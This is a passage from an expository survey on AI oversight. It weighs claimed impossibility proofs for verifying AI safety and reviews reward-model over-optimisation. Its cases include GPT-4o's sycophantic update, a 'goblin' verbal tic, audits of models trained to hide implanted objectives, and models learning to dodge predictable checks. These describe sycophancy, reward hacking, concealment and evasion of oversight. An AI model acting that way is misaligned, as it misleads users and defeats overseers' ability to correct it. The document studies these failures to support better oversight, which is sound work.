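These comparisons don't prove that the help caused the losses, and on two of the eight question sets the assistants lacked the web search that the AI had when tested alone. Still, an overseer who looks only at overall accuracy could adopt a tool that stops people from making the corrections they were there to make. Neither of these methods supplied an opponent, which in debate at least gives the person a reason to doubt each side.

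## Proofs that safety cannot be fully specified or verified

The judges in these experiments were often wrong, but better training or tools might make them more accurate. Several researchers go further and argue that a complete check of an AI system's safety is mathematically impossible, whoever does it. Some of their theorems are standard and correct, others have faulty proofs, and several of their conclusions go well beyond what the theorems establish.

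### Rice's theorem

Suppose a program controls a valve that must stay shut, and somebody sells a checker that supposedly reads any program and reports correctly whether it will ever open the valve. A hostile programmer could write this program:

1. Run the checker on a copy of this program.
2. If the checker reports "safe", open the valve.
3. If it reports "unsafe", stop.

Either verdict is wrong. If the checker never gives a verdict, the valve stays shut, so the program is safe but the checker has failed to recognise it. So no checker can be right about every program. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) uses the same argument to show that no program can tell, for every AI, whether its outputs will always be acceptable.

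Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to any property that depends only on what a program computes, provided some programs have the property and others lack it. "Never opens the valve" is such a property. The theorem doesn't cover "contains fewer than 100 instructions", which concerns the program's text and which anyone can check by counting.

People can still prove that many particular programs are safe. The theorem also doesn't apply to a checker that may answer "don't know". Such a checker could approve a program that does nothing, decline to approve the hostile one, and never be wrong.

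In 2021 Alfonseca and others used Rice's theorem to argue that no general method can tell whether an AI would harm people or could be contained. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, replied that the theorem leaves open whether a general method could check for some traits people might want in a machine. Containment, for instance, depends on what a machine is connected to as well as on its program, so the same program may be harmless on an isolated computer but dangerous on a bank's network.

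### Finite systems and systems that change

Rice's theorem concerns programs with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A typical neural network takes a fixed number of input bits, L, and always halts, so an overseer could in principle test all 2ᴸ inputs, which is about 10³⁰¹ tests for 1,000 bits. Melo and colleagues conclude that requiring AI systems to halt would make their alignment decidable, though not necessarily practical to check.

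But even if a program always stops, an exhaustive check requires a limit on the size of its input. For example, a program might take a number n, run a second program for n steps, and open the valve if the second program has finished by then. The first program always stops, but it is safe for every n only if the second runs forever, and no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program runs forever.

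If an AI rewrites its own code, a proof about today's version may not cover tomorrow's. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can tell whether a system known to be safe will still be safe after its next change. One of the paper's own examples shows that its theorem doesn't establish this. In the example, a program has the desired property if it answers every input, and the change deletes every answer except the one for input 0. No algorithm can decide whether today's program has the property, but an overseer who knows that it does can be certain that tomorrow's won't.

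Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can, in principle, check any fixed finite system. An overseer could therefore hold back each new version until it passes a check, if the check is practical to run.

### Finding a consistent reading of the rules

In *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (2025), Robin Young, a computer scientist at Cambridge, studies whether an AI can verify that it has understood its own rules. Young reduces this question to whether a set of ambiguous rules has at least one consistent reading.

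In the paper's example, an AI must be helpful, be honest and protect privacy, and each term has two possible meanings.

| Term | First meaning | Second meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Do what users ask | Serve users' best interests |
| Honest | Don't state falsehoods | Actively correct misconceptions |
| Privacy | Don't share data | Don't record conversations |

Two constraints rule out three of the eight combinations. The first meaning of "helpful" excludes the second meaning of "privacy", because an AI needs a record of the conversation to do what users ask. The second meaning of "honest" requires the second meaning of "helpful", because correcting misconceptions may go against what users ask for.

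With n ambiguous terms, there are 2ⁿ combinations of readings. Young proves that deciding whether any combination is consistent is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. The proof starts from 3-satisfiability, an NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values meets a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Young turns each variable into an ambiguous term and each condition into a constraint. A fast method for finding consistent readings would therefore also solve 3-satisfiability quickly, so no such method exists if P ≠ NP.

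An AI that answers quickly when its rules are complex may still have verified them completely, though Young infers that it can't have. The theorem describes how the worst-case time grows as rule books get longer, but a developer can spend months finding a consistent reading of one rule book before release. Some long rule books are also easy to interpret consistently. Each constraint in Young's example involves only two terms, and computer scientists have fast methods for any number of such constraints.

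Young argues that average cases are not reassuring, because attackers look for the worst ones. But attackers mostly control only the prompts, since developers write the rules, although a prompt can introduce ambiguous terms of its own.

Anyone can easily confirm a reading by checking the constraints one at a time. A developer could publish a reading for a regulator to check, but the regulator would still have to ask whether it is the intended one, because the five consistent readings in the example differ on all three terms. Young suggests that an AI should stop or ask a person when it finds consistent readings that differ on a safety-critical term, and recommends writing rules that depend on one another as little as possible.

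### How much of "harm" a specification can capture

In *What is Harm?* (2025), Young argues that no specification can capture everything about harm. Let O be the correct answer to whether a case is harmful, and I the specification. The entropy H(O) is the uncertainty about O, measured in bits, before anyone consults the specification. The mutual information I(O;I) is how much of that uncertainty the specification removes on average. Young's theorem is

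I(O;I) < H(O)

By a standard result, I(O;I) can't exceed H(O), because a specification can't remove more uncertainty than there is. The two are equal exactly when the specification determines the right answer in every case. To rule out equality, Young assumes that harm is external to the specification and therefore contains information the specification lacks, which is what the theorem is meant to prove. But a description can be complete even when the thing it describes is external to it, as a list of the United Nations' members can be.

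A later summary, Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025), derives the inequality from externality and the data processing inequality, which states that processing data can't add information about its source. That result also allows equality.

Young may still be right about harm. People disagree about whether a hospital should treat five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries, and no specification will match everyone's view. But this is an argument about ethics and language, and the inequality adds little to it.

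Young also proposes measuring alignment by the ratio I(O;I)/H(O), where a lower value means a more dangerous system. To compare two hypothetical criteria, suppose 10 of 100 actions are harmful, which makes H(O) about 0.47 bits.

| Criterion | Harmful actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked | I(O;I) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 20 | 0.19 bits | 0.41 |
| Precise | 1 | 0 | 0.39 bits | 0.83 |

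The cautious criterion allows no harm but gets half the score, because the ratio also penalises it for blocking harmless actions. A criterion can therefore be safe without capturing the whole concept of harm, as long as people can do without the actions it refuses.

Young's later work proposes something similar for robots. Hardware would limit a robot's speed, force and reach regardless of its software's commands, just as a circuit breaker trips when the current is too high. Such limits can't stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice.

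### The Alignment Trap

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues from five "pillars of impossibility" that nobody can make highly capable AI safe through machine learning. The best-supported pillar concerns verification. For any logical formula with m true-or-false variables, one can build an AI that takes values for those variables as input and acts safely when they make the formula true and unsafely when they make it false. The AI is safe on all 2ᵐ inputs only if the formula is always true. Deciding whether it is always true is coNP-complete, which means that a single bad input proves the AI unsafe, but there may be no short proof that it is safe. The hardness result covers perfect safety and any permitted error rate below 2⁻ᵐ.

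The error rates the theorem covers get smaller as a system becomes more complex. When m is 30, 2⁻ᵐ is already just under one in a billion, and it halves with each additional variable. This contradicts Yao's claim that the one-in-a-billion error rate required in high-stakes uses falls within this hard region for any sufficiently complex system.

An overseer who accepts an error rate of one in a billion could run about three billion random tests. If none failed, the overseer could be 95 per cent confident that the error rate was below that limit. The number of tests doesn't grow with m, but random tests can still miss a rare input that an attacker would search for.

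The argument also rests on the claim that safe systems take up zero volume among all possible settings of a neural network's parameters, so that training will almost never find one. Yao's proof starts from a safe system and changes its parameters until it becomes unsafe. But a system with some safety margin stays safe under small enough changes, so it has a region of safe systems around it. Yao's own experiment also counts against the claim. Random choice would almost never hit a set with zero volume, yet 0.372 per cent of 50,000 randomly chosen policies of a simple kind, or about 186, met the safety threshold.

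Yao also calculates how rare safe behaviour is by assuming that only one function is safe. There are 65,536 functions that assign a yes or no to every four-bit input, so only one in 65,536 would be safe. If mistakes were dangerous on only three of the 16 inputs, one function in eight would be safe. Rarity is also a poor guide to what people can build. Hardly any possible functions sort a list, but programmers write them.

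Any system that meets a strict limit on its error rate also meets a looser one, so the systems that meet the strict limit are a subset of those that meet the loose one. Yao assumes the reverse when trying to extend the results from perfect safety to small error rates.

### Sound, complete and tractable

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that a verifier can be any two of sound, complete and tractable, but not all three. A verifier is sound if it never approves a misaligned system, complete if it approves every aligned one, and tractable if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the system.

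The first part of the argument uses two known results. Verifying properties of ordinary neural networks is NP-complete, and Rice's theorem covers systems that can carry out any computation. Agarwal acknowledges that Rice's theorem doesn't cover language models with limited context and numerical precision, which leaves only the NP-completeness result for these models. That result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that a particular network is hard to verify.

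In the second part, Agarwal argues that a tractable verifier can try only finitely many inputs, and two systems may agree on all of those but differ on others. The paper's example is a classifier that outputs 1 for inputs above a threshold θ and 0 otherwise, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A classifier with θ at 0.04 is aligned and one with θ at 0.06 is not, but they differ only on inputs between those values, so tests on other inputs can't tell them apart.

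But Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, and anyone who reads θ can tell whether the system is aligned. Even a verifier limited to tests could try the input 0.05, on which the two classifiers differ. In the more precise version of the proof, Agarwal avoids this by placing the boundary between aligned and misaligned after fixing the tests, but a real overseer would know the boundary before choosing tests.

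The argument is sound for overseers who can only test a system from outside and don't know where it might fail. It doesn't apply to mathematical proofs, which can cover infinitely many cases, as the incubator's certificate did. Gumbau Mezquita argues that an AI can fool any checker with limited time, but that proof also assumes the checker sees only a finite sample of the AI's behaviour.

Agarwal tested interval bound propagation, a sound but incomplete check that calculates lower and upper bounds on a network's output over a whole range of inputs. For a small network with 32 hidden units, it proved that the output was at least 0.5 over 49 per cent of the region where developers wanted this property. It neither proved nor disproved the property for larger parts of the region. Agarwal treats this as a loss of completeness, but the network was only 95 per cent accurate, so the property may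 have been false somewhere in those parts.

### Systems built to be checked

The hardness results apply to a checker that must handle any system it receives. An overseer can instead refuse any system that comes without a certificate, as ARIA's gatekeeper would. The hostile valve program would then never run, so it would do no harm. Anyone who wants to run a system has to make it simple enough to prove safe.

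Melo and colleagues suggest building AI systems from parts with proven properties and combining the parts only in ways that preserve those properties. They also describe a filter that runs a judge function on every output and replaces any rejected output with a default the judge accepts. Everything the filtered system outputs therefore passes the judge function, even if nobody understands the AI inside it.

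The filter needs an acceptable default for every situation. A chatbot can decline to answer, but an autopilot that rejects a steering command still has to steer. Melo and colleagues' method assumes that the judge function is given, and they regard defining it as the main practical difficulty.

Rice's theorem implies that any sound checker that always reaches a verdict will reject some safe programs, however much the technique improves. It doesn't establish whether people need any of the rejected programs. Nobody has shown that a highly capable AI can come with a useful proof of safety, and developers didn't build today's language models with such proofs in mind, so the reply is more helpful for future designs than for systems already in use. People can also create hard cases deliberately, using cryptographic techniques to hide properties in a trained model that efficient tests won't find.

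### Whether the theorems favour either side

A system that computes its own safety criterion is a program, so Rice's theorem applies to it too. Fox argues that, as far as physicists know, no machine can compute anything that an ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory couldn't. Like a person, an AI couldn't build the perfect valve checker. Greater computing power would let it solve larger cases of an NP-complete problem, but it still couldn't solve the worst cases once they were large enough.

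Gumbau Mezquita uses this point to argue against AI supervisors. A supervisor able to understand a general AI would itself be a general AI and need its own supervisor, and so on without end. The argument assumes that the supervisor must be able to represent everything the other system does, and that the supervisor also rewrites itself. Neither is necessary if the supervised system must supply a proof. Lean's kernel is a small program that doesn't rewrite itself, and it can check proofs about far more complicated systems. The regress is a more serious problem for overseers who accept an AI's verdict without a proof.

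The complexity results fit best with dividing the work between people and AI. People may need an AI to find a consistent reading of a long rule book, but they can check that reading without trusting the AI. The claim that no dangerous input exists is harder to check this way because it may have no short proof, though the theorems about debate cover such claims in principle.

If Young's inequality holds, it applies to learned preferences as much as to written rules, so an AI's own measure of harm would be incomplete too. That measure could still contain more information than a document people can read. If people write a rubric only by summarising the AI's measure, the data processing inequality implies that the rubric can't contain more information about harm than the measure. This modestly favours trusting the AI's measure, but a measure that contains more information about harm can still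 allow more harm, as the precise criterion does in the comparison above.

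## Learned reward models that went wrong

That comparison treats each criterion's mistakes as fixed. The mistakes matter more once developers train a system against a learned score, because training reinforces whatever the score overrates. The usual result is over-optimisation, which Lambert's *Over Optimization* describes as a pattern in which the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure improves for a time and then declines.

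Over-optimisation is easy to confuse with overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, so developers can detect overfitting by testing on new examples. An over-optimised model also scores well on new examples, because it has become better at earning the score, so developers need a second measure to notice the problem. Lambert cites an experiment in which researchers split their preference data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a chatbot to score well on one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other.

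### Why a high score can mislead

Part of the problem comes from selecting the highest-scoring response. Suppose each response's score is its true quality plus an unrelated error, and that both follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest-scoring of 100 responses will score about 3.5 but have a true quality of only about 1.8, with error making up the other half of the score. A scorer that made no errors would have picked a response with a true quality of about 2.5.

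Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When quality and error are independent, normally distributed and average zero,

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. Under this rule, a higher score always means higher expected quality. Selection can therefore explain why responses are worse than their scores suggest, but not why they get worse as training goes on.

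Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to outputs unlike the reward model's training data. Suppose labellers compared answers of ordinary length, and the longer ones were usually better. The reward model may learn that longer is always better. Training then produces answers far longer than any the labellers saw, and at some point the extra length stops helping. The reward model has no training data on answers that long, so it keeps giving longer answers higher scores.

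### Measuring the decline

OpenAI's Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied how far developers could safely optimise against a reward model. This required ratings of huge numbers of responses, which would have cost too much to collect from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 per cent of those labels and kept the rest for testing. Finally, they optimised responses against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

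They used either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the reward model simply picks the highest-scoring of n responses. The researchers measured how far either method had moved from the original model by the KL divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new responses, where π and π₀ are the new and original probabilities of response y. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for its square root, they found that these curves fitted the gold score, measured from its starting point:

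best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α measures the early gains and β measures how strongly they reverse. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n reaches its highest quality at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 responses per prompt. More responses than that make the chosen one worse, although its score from the small reward model keeps improving. The researchers proposed the best-of-n curve after seeing data for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

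Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality declined less. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did little better than guessing. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving away from the original model, but this worked no better than stopping early. Gao and colleagues also calculated that, if α and β stayed the same, collecting new comparisons and refitting the reward model k times during training would add βd log k to the final quality.

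The gold model made this precision possible, but it also limits what an overseer can learn from the experiment. Real labellers sometimes prefer answers that only appear to be right, and the experiment leaves out that error because it treats the gold model's scores as the truth. The language models were also too weak to manipulate the scorer deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for systems that can.

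### Larger models and different blind spots

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. It reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits those methods, and that correcting for length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

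√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Squaring the number of comparisons, from 600 to 360,000, would therefore raise the achievable gain by only about 41 per cent. The formula also suggests a rule for when to stop, which is to let K grow in line with log M. Pushing further spends effort on the reward model's errors. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and an idealised version of reinforcement learning, but didn't train a model.

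Over-optimisation doesn't always end in collapse. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models against reward models from each family. By the end of training, 41 to 66 per cent of the gain in score was not matched by a gain in the gold reward, which came from two larger reward models. True quality levelled off instead of falling, which the researchers attribute to a penalty on moving away from the original model.

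Their two reward models each matched the gold reward on 79.8 per cent of unseen comparisons, but the models trained against them failed in opposite ways. The table shows how the trained models handled factual questions and questions about things that don't exist, such as invented novels and laws.

| Language model | Reward model | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
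|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None yet | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | None yet | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to responses with confident details, and the Llama one gave higher scores to responses that made a show of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. Neither model checked facts. An overseer who knew only their accuracy could not have predicted either failure. But the researchers could detect the Qwen model's preference for invented details without interpreting its weights, by comparing its scores for responses written before reinforcement learning.

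A reward model that is more accurate on a fixed test can still produce a worse model when used for training. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained AI judges to compare short stories, then used the judges to train AI writers. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, judges that answered immediately produced the better writer, according to a larger reference judge. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. A smaller check with another reference judge was inconclusive. Larger judges generally produced better writers, even when the judge was larger than the writer.

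Larger reward models help in commercial practice too. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that reward models with 72 billion parameters handled unfamiliar outputs better than smaller ones and were less influenced by style. But its successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), uses a judge with 235 billion parameters and still adjusts the scores to discourage long responses. The models being trained are also improving. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), researchers planted a fake reward for the word "absolutely", and models that reasoned before responding exploited it sooner, though the others caught up.

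### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In an exchange Lambert reproduces, a user claimed to be a god and a prophet, and the model answered, "That's incredibly powerful." By April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

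OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

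An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a flattering reply −1 and the users' ratings give it +2. If the primary signal has 80 per cent of the weight, the reply's total score is −0.4 and training discourages it. If that share drops to 60 per cent, the total rises to +0.2 and training encourages the reply, even though neither signal's score has changed.

Before release, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but their complaints were mostly about tone and style, and nobody specifically reported flattery. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged flattery, but none of the tests required before release measured it. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease and released the update. It later called this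 the wrong decision and promised to block releases over such concerns even when the measurements look good.

This failure is hard to blame on opacity. Anyone can understand a thumbs-up, and OpenAI doesn't say that a learned model turned the ratings into rewards. The ratings recorded what users liked, and users sometimes like agreement. The combined effect of the signals was harder to predict, and an unreadable primary signal might have made that worse, but OpenAI doesn't describe how that signal worked. Opacity also didn't delay the discovery much, since OpenAI noticed the problem within days of release. OpenAI missed it before release because it lacked a test for it and gave the experts' impressions too little weight.

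The case gives some support to letting human judgement have the last word, because a few experts sensed a fault that did not show up in the measurements. It also shows the risk of doing so, since the users' approval was human judgement too.

### The goblins

Later OpenAI models developed the more innocent habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to its source.

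The first clear signs came in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins a few times asked for "goblin" and "gremlin" to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the release, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

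The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and under one option, Nerdy, the model was instructed to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses did.

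OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI audited.

That explained the goblins in Nerdy responses, but not elsewhere. The reward signal applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet during training, mentions of the creatures increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from one setting to the other, and suspects that reusing the model's outputs as examples in later training reinforced it. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of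 frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after the first word count. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it often mentioned goblins even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to reduce these mentions.

Opacity may have contributed to this failure. OpenAI says it was unaware that it was rewarding creatures so highly, and reviewers would probably have rejected a written rule that awarded points for goblins. But OpenAI does not explain why the signal favoured them or what kind of scorer produced it. If the scorer was a language model following written instructions, people could have read all of those instructions without finding any mention of goblins.

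The delay had more to do with priorities, since word counts had exposed the habit in November and OpenAI chose not to pursue it. When OpenAI did investigate, it found the responsible signal by comparing scores with and without the words, and didn't need to work out what was happening inside the network. But mentions of goblins are unusually easy to count. If a reward signal slightly favoured understating risks, no single word would reveal it, and users might not complain.

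### Looking for an objective that someone has hidden

OpenAI's investigators started from a symptom that users could see. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic set auditors a harder task. Its researchers deliberately trained a model to satisfy a reward model's biases, and the auditors, as outsiders, had to discover that objective. Opacity can't have caused this fault, because the researchers planted it.

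*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to 56 language models. Each has one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as deferring to users or secret loyalty to a country, and doesn't admit to it when asked. The researchers built an AI investigator and gave it different tools. The most effective tools used other models to write a wide variety of prompts for the target model. Success depended heavily on how the target had been trained. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents were easier to expose than those that had learned it from demonstrations, and stronger training against admitting the behaviour made models harder to expose.

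Opacity does delay discovery in this case, because an auditor who could read a model's objective directly would find it even if the model had been trained not to reveal it. The results also suggest that questioning a model from outside is least reliable when it has been trained to conceal something, and an overseer usually can't tell in advance whether it has.

### When correcting one bias creates another

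Developers who find a bias usually try to subtract it from the score. In May 2026, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, showed that this can move the problem somewhere else. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters against a widely used reward model and charged it for length:

new score = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They ran the training four times at each of three settings, with λ at 0, 4 and 8.

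| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers to open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The responses became shorter, as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate. Its results on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have concluded that the training had worked. Without the penalty, training didn't change confidence or accuracy, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. Lamparth and colleagues suggest this probably happened because expressions of doubt make responses longer, so a length penalty discourages them, and because reward models tend to score confident responses higher.

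They also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can reliably detect such a shift, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. Such a test shows how the corrected score ranks those responses, but not which new responses a particular model will produce when trained on that score. They construct four starting models for which every such test gives identical results. With one, the correction succeeds; with another, it succeeds but strengthens a different bias; and with the other two, quality falls. To tell these outcomes apart, developers have to examine what the trained model produces and measure other features as well as the one they corrected. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough to show that the bias had been removed rather than shifted to another feature.

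The penalty in this experiment was readable because it only counted tokens, but the underlying reward model was opaque. Nobody could list everything else it might overrate, which made the side effect harder to foresee. The same substitution could happen with a readable score if its items were correlated, but people would at least know which items to watch.

Developers can get some warning by running the old and new reward models on the same responses. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, predict the change in a feature, such as the number of headings, from

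change in feature ≈ κ × Cov(feature, new score − old score)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if, among responses to the same prompt, those with more of the feature tend to gain more from the edit, and κ is a constant fitted to the data. The forecast requires no knowledge of how either reward model works. It was right about the direction of all 20 changes for which it was consistent across six starting models, and it explained 82 per cent of the overall change after 200 training steps. The researchers had excluded two edits that made responses grow uncontrollably long.

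Forecasting whether an edit would reduce unearned reward was harder. For the first 30 steps, the method ranked the edits almost perfectly. By step 200, the ranking of the researchers' artificial edits had reversed, but three realistic upgrades to the reward model kept their order. So a developer can learn a good deal about an unreadable score by testing it, but has to keep testing as the model changes.

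Another option is to check some responses with a better measure during training. In the experiment with the Qwen and Llama reward models, Wang and colleagues replaced the learned score with the gold reward on a share of responses and penalized the model for unearned reward. Frequent checks with small penalties worked better than rare checks with large ones. When a fixed rule decided which responses to check, slightly more responses than expected fell just short of triggering a check, an early sign that models can learn to avoid predictable checks.

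### What a learned reward captures

These failures don't show that developers would do better without learned rewards. As Lambert points out, nobody has a universally good reward function for chatbots. People can recognise a clear explanation or a tactful reply even when they can't write down what makes it clear or tactful, and a reward model can learn from thousands of their choices. Even in the experiment with the Qwen and Llama reward models, between a third and three-fifths of the gain in score was real.

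*Nemotron-Cascade* used a program to check whether responses followed instructions such as "write a summary within 300 words". A badly written summary could get full marks if it was short enough, and training on the program alone made the model's responses less appealing to a judge of overall quality. Training on a learned reward raised scores for overall quality by 18 to 20 points but lowered scores for following exact instructions by 12 to 21.

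For some models, the developers combined the two. A response that broke any instruction scored 0. A response that followed them all scored 1, plus an amount between 0 and 1 that depended on the reward model. The learned score could therefore affect the ranking of acceptable responses but couldn't raise an unacceptable one above them. An overseer could similarly set a readable safety limit that no learned score can override. This would protect against the dangers somebody had written down, but training could still exploit the learned score's errors on everything else.

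Another objection to learned reward models is that they discard much of what they learn. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes them as compressing truthfulness, tone, safety and other values into a single number. A valid proof and a fabricated argument can therefore receive the same score. Some developers try to recover the lost detail by turning a reward model into a rubric.

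A learned score for an unwritten preference is more useful when someone can tell that it has stopped tracking that preference. If a chatbot's style gets worse, users complain, experts notice, and the developer can restore an earlier version. Gao and colleagues could find the point where quality began to fall only because they had a gold model to check against. An overseer who uses a learned score to approve irreversible actions may have no such reference and may be unable to restore the previous version in time.

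## Whether readable and human-judged criteria hold up better

Supporters of readable criteria want developers to train on rubrics, unit tests and direct human judgments instead of reward models, because nobody can read what a reward model rewards. But in 2026 several research groups found that training on rubrics can lead to over-optimisation too.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

In training, each prompt usually has its own rubric. Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for something the response should do and negative for something it should avoid. A judge, normally a language model, decides whether each criterion holds. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn the verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1:

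R = [Σ₊ w·g + Σ₋ |w|·(1 − g)] / Σ |w|

Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the judge decides the criterion holds and 0 if not. Σ₊ adds up the positive criteria and Σ₋ the negative ones, so a response earns points for including what it should and avoiding what it shouldn't.

The following invented rubric is for a parent who writes that a six-week-old baby has a fever, which at that age needs urgent medical attention.

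| Criterion | Weight | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get urgent medical care | 5 | Yes | No |
| Lists warning signs | 3 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 2 | No | Yes |
| Mentions giving fluids | 2 | No | Yes |
| Recommends aspirin | −4 | No | No |

The first reply scores (5 + 4)/16, or 0.56. The second scores (3 + 2 + 2 + 4)/16, or 0.69, so training would favour the reply that doesn't send the baby to a doctor. Each criterion is sensible by itself, but adding up the points lets three lesser pieces of advice outweigh a missing referral. Raising the first weight to 8 would reverse the order here, but the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined have about 26 criteria each, so a reply could collect many more minor points.

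### Extracting a rubric from a reward model

OpenAI's ARGO method searches for a written rubric that reproduces the choices of an unreadable reward model (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, 2026).

1. A language model writes many candidate rubrics.
2. A judge uses each rubric to compare pairs of responses, and ARGO measures how closely its preferences match the reward model's.
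3. Training makes the writer more likely to produce rubrics like the ones that matched best.
4. ARGO rewrites the writer's instructions to include what worked and what didn't, and the cycle repeats.

The second step measures the average KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, so confident disagreements count for far more than narrow ones. If the reward model gives the first response a 55 per cent chance of being better and the judge gives it 45, the penalty is 0.02. If the figures are 95 and 5, it is 2.65.

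Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models. One learned from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users. In its rubric, concrete results were "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies", and accepting the user's premise was favoured over questioning it. The other learned from experts who knew OpenAI's policies, and its rubric put more emphasis on accuracy and short, direct answers. A third reward model, for web page design, preferred a page with a better layout even though some of its buttons didn't work. A reviewer would want to know about biases like these before training.

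Rubrics that ARGO fitted to the first reward model's choices were about 76 per cent accurate on unseen pairs, compared with about 64 per cent for rubrics fitted to users' original choices. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out noise in people's choices. They don't state plainly what the 64 per cent is measured against. If it is agreement with the reward model, the comparison favours the rubrics fitted to that model. Even at 76 per cent, the rubric's choices differ from the reward model's on about a quarter of pairs, so the rubric could omit a bias that matters only in those pairs.

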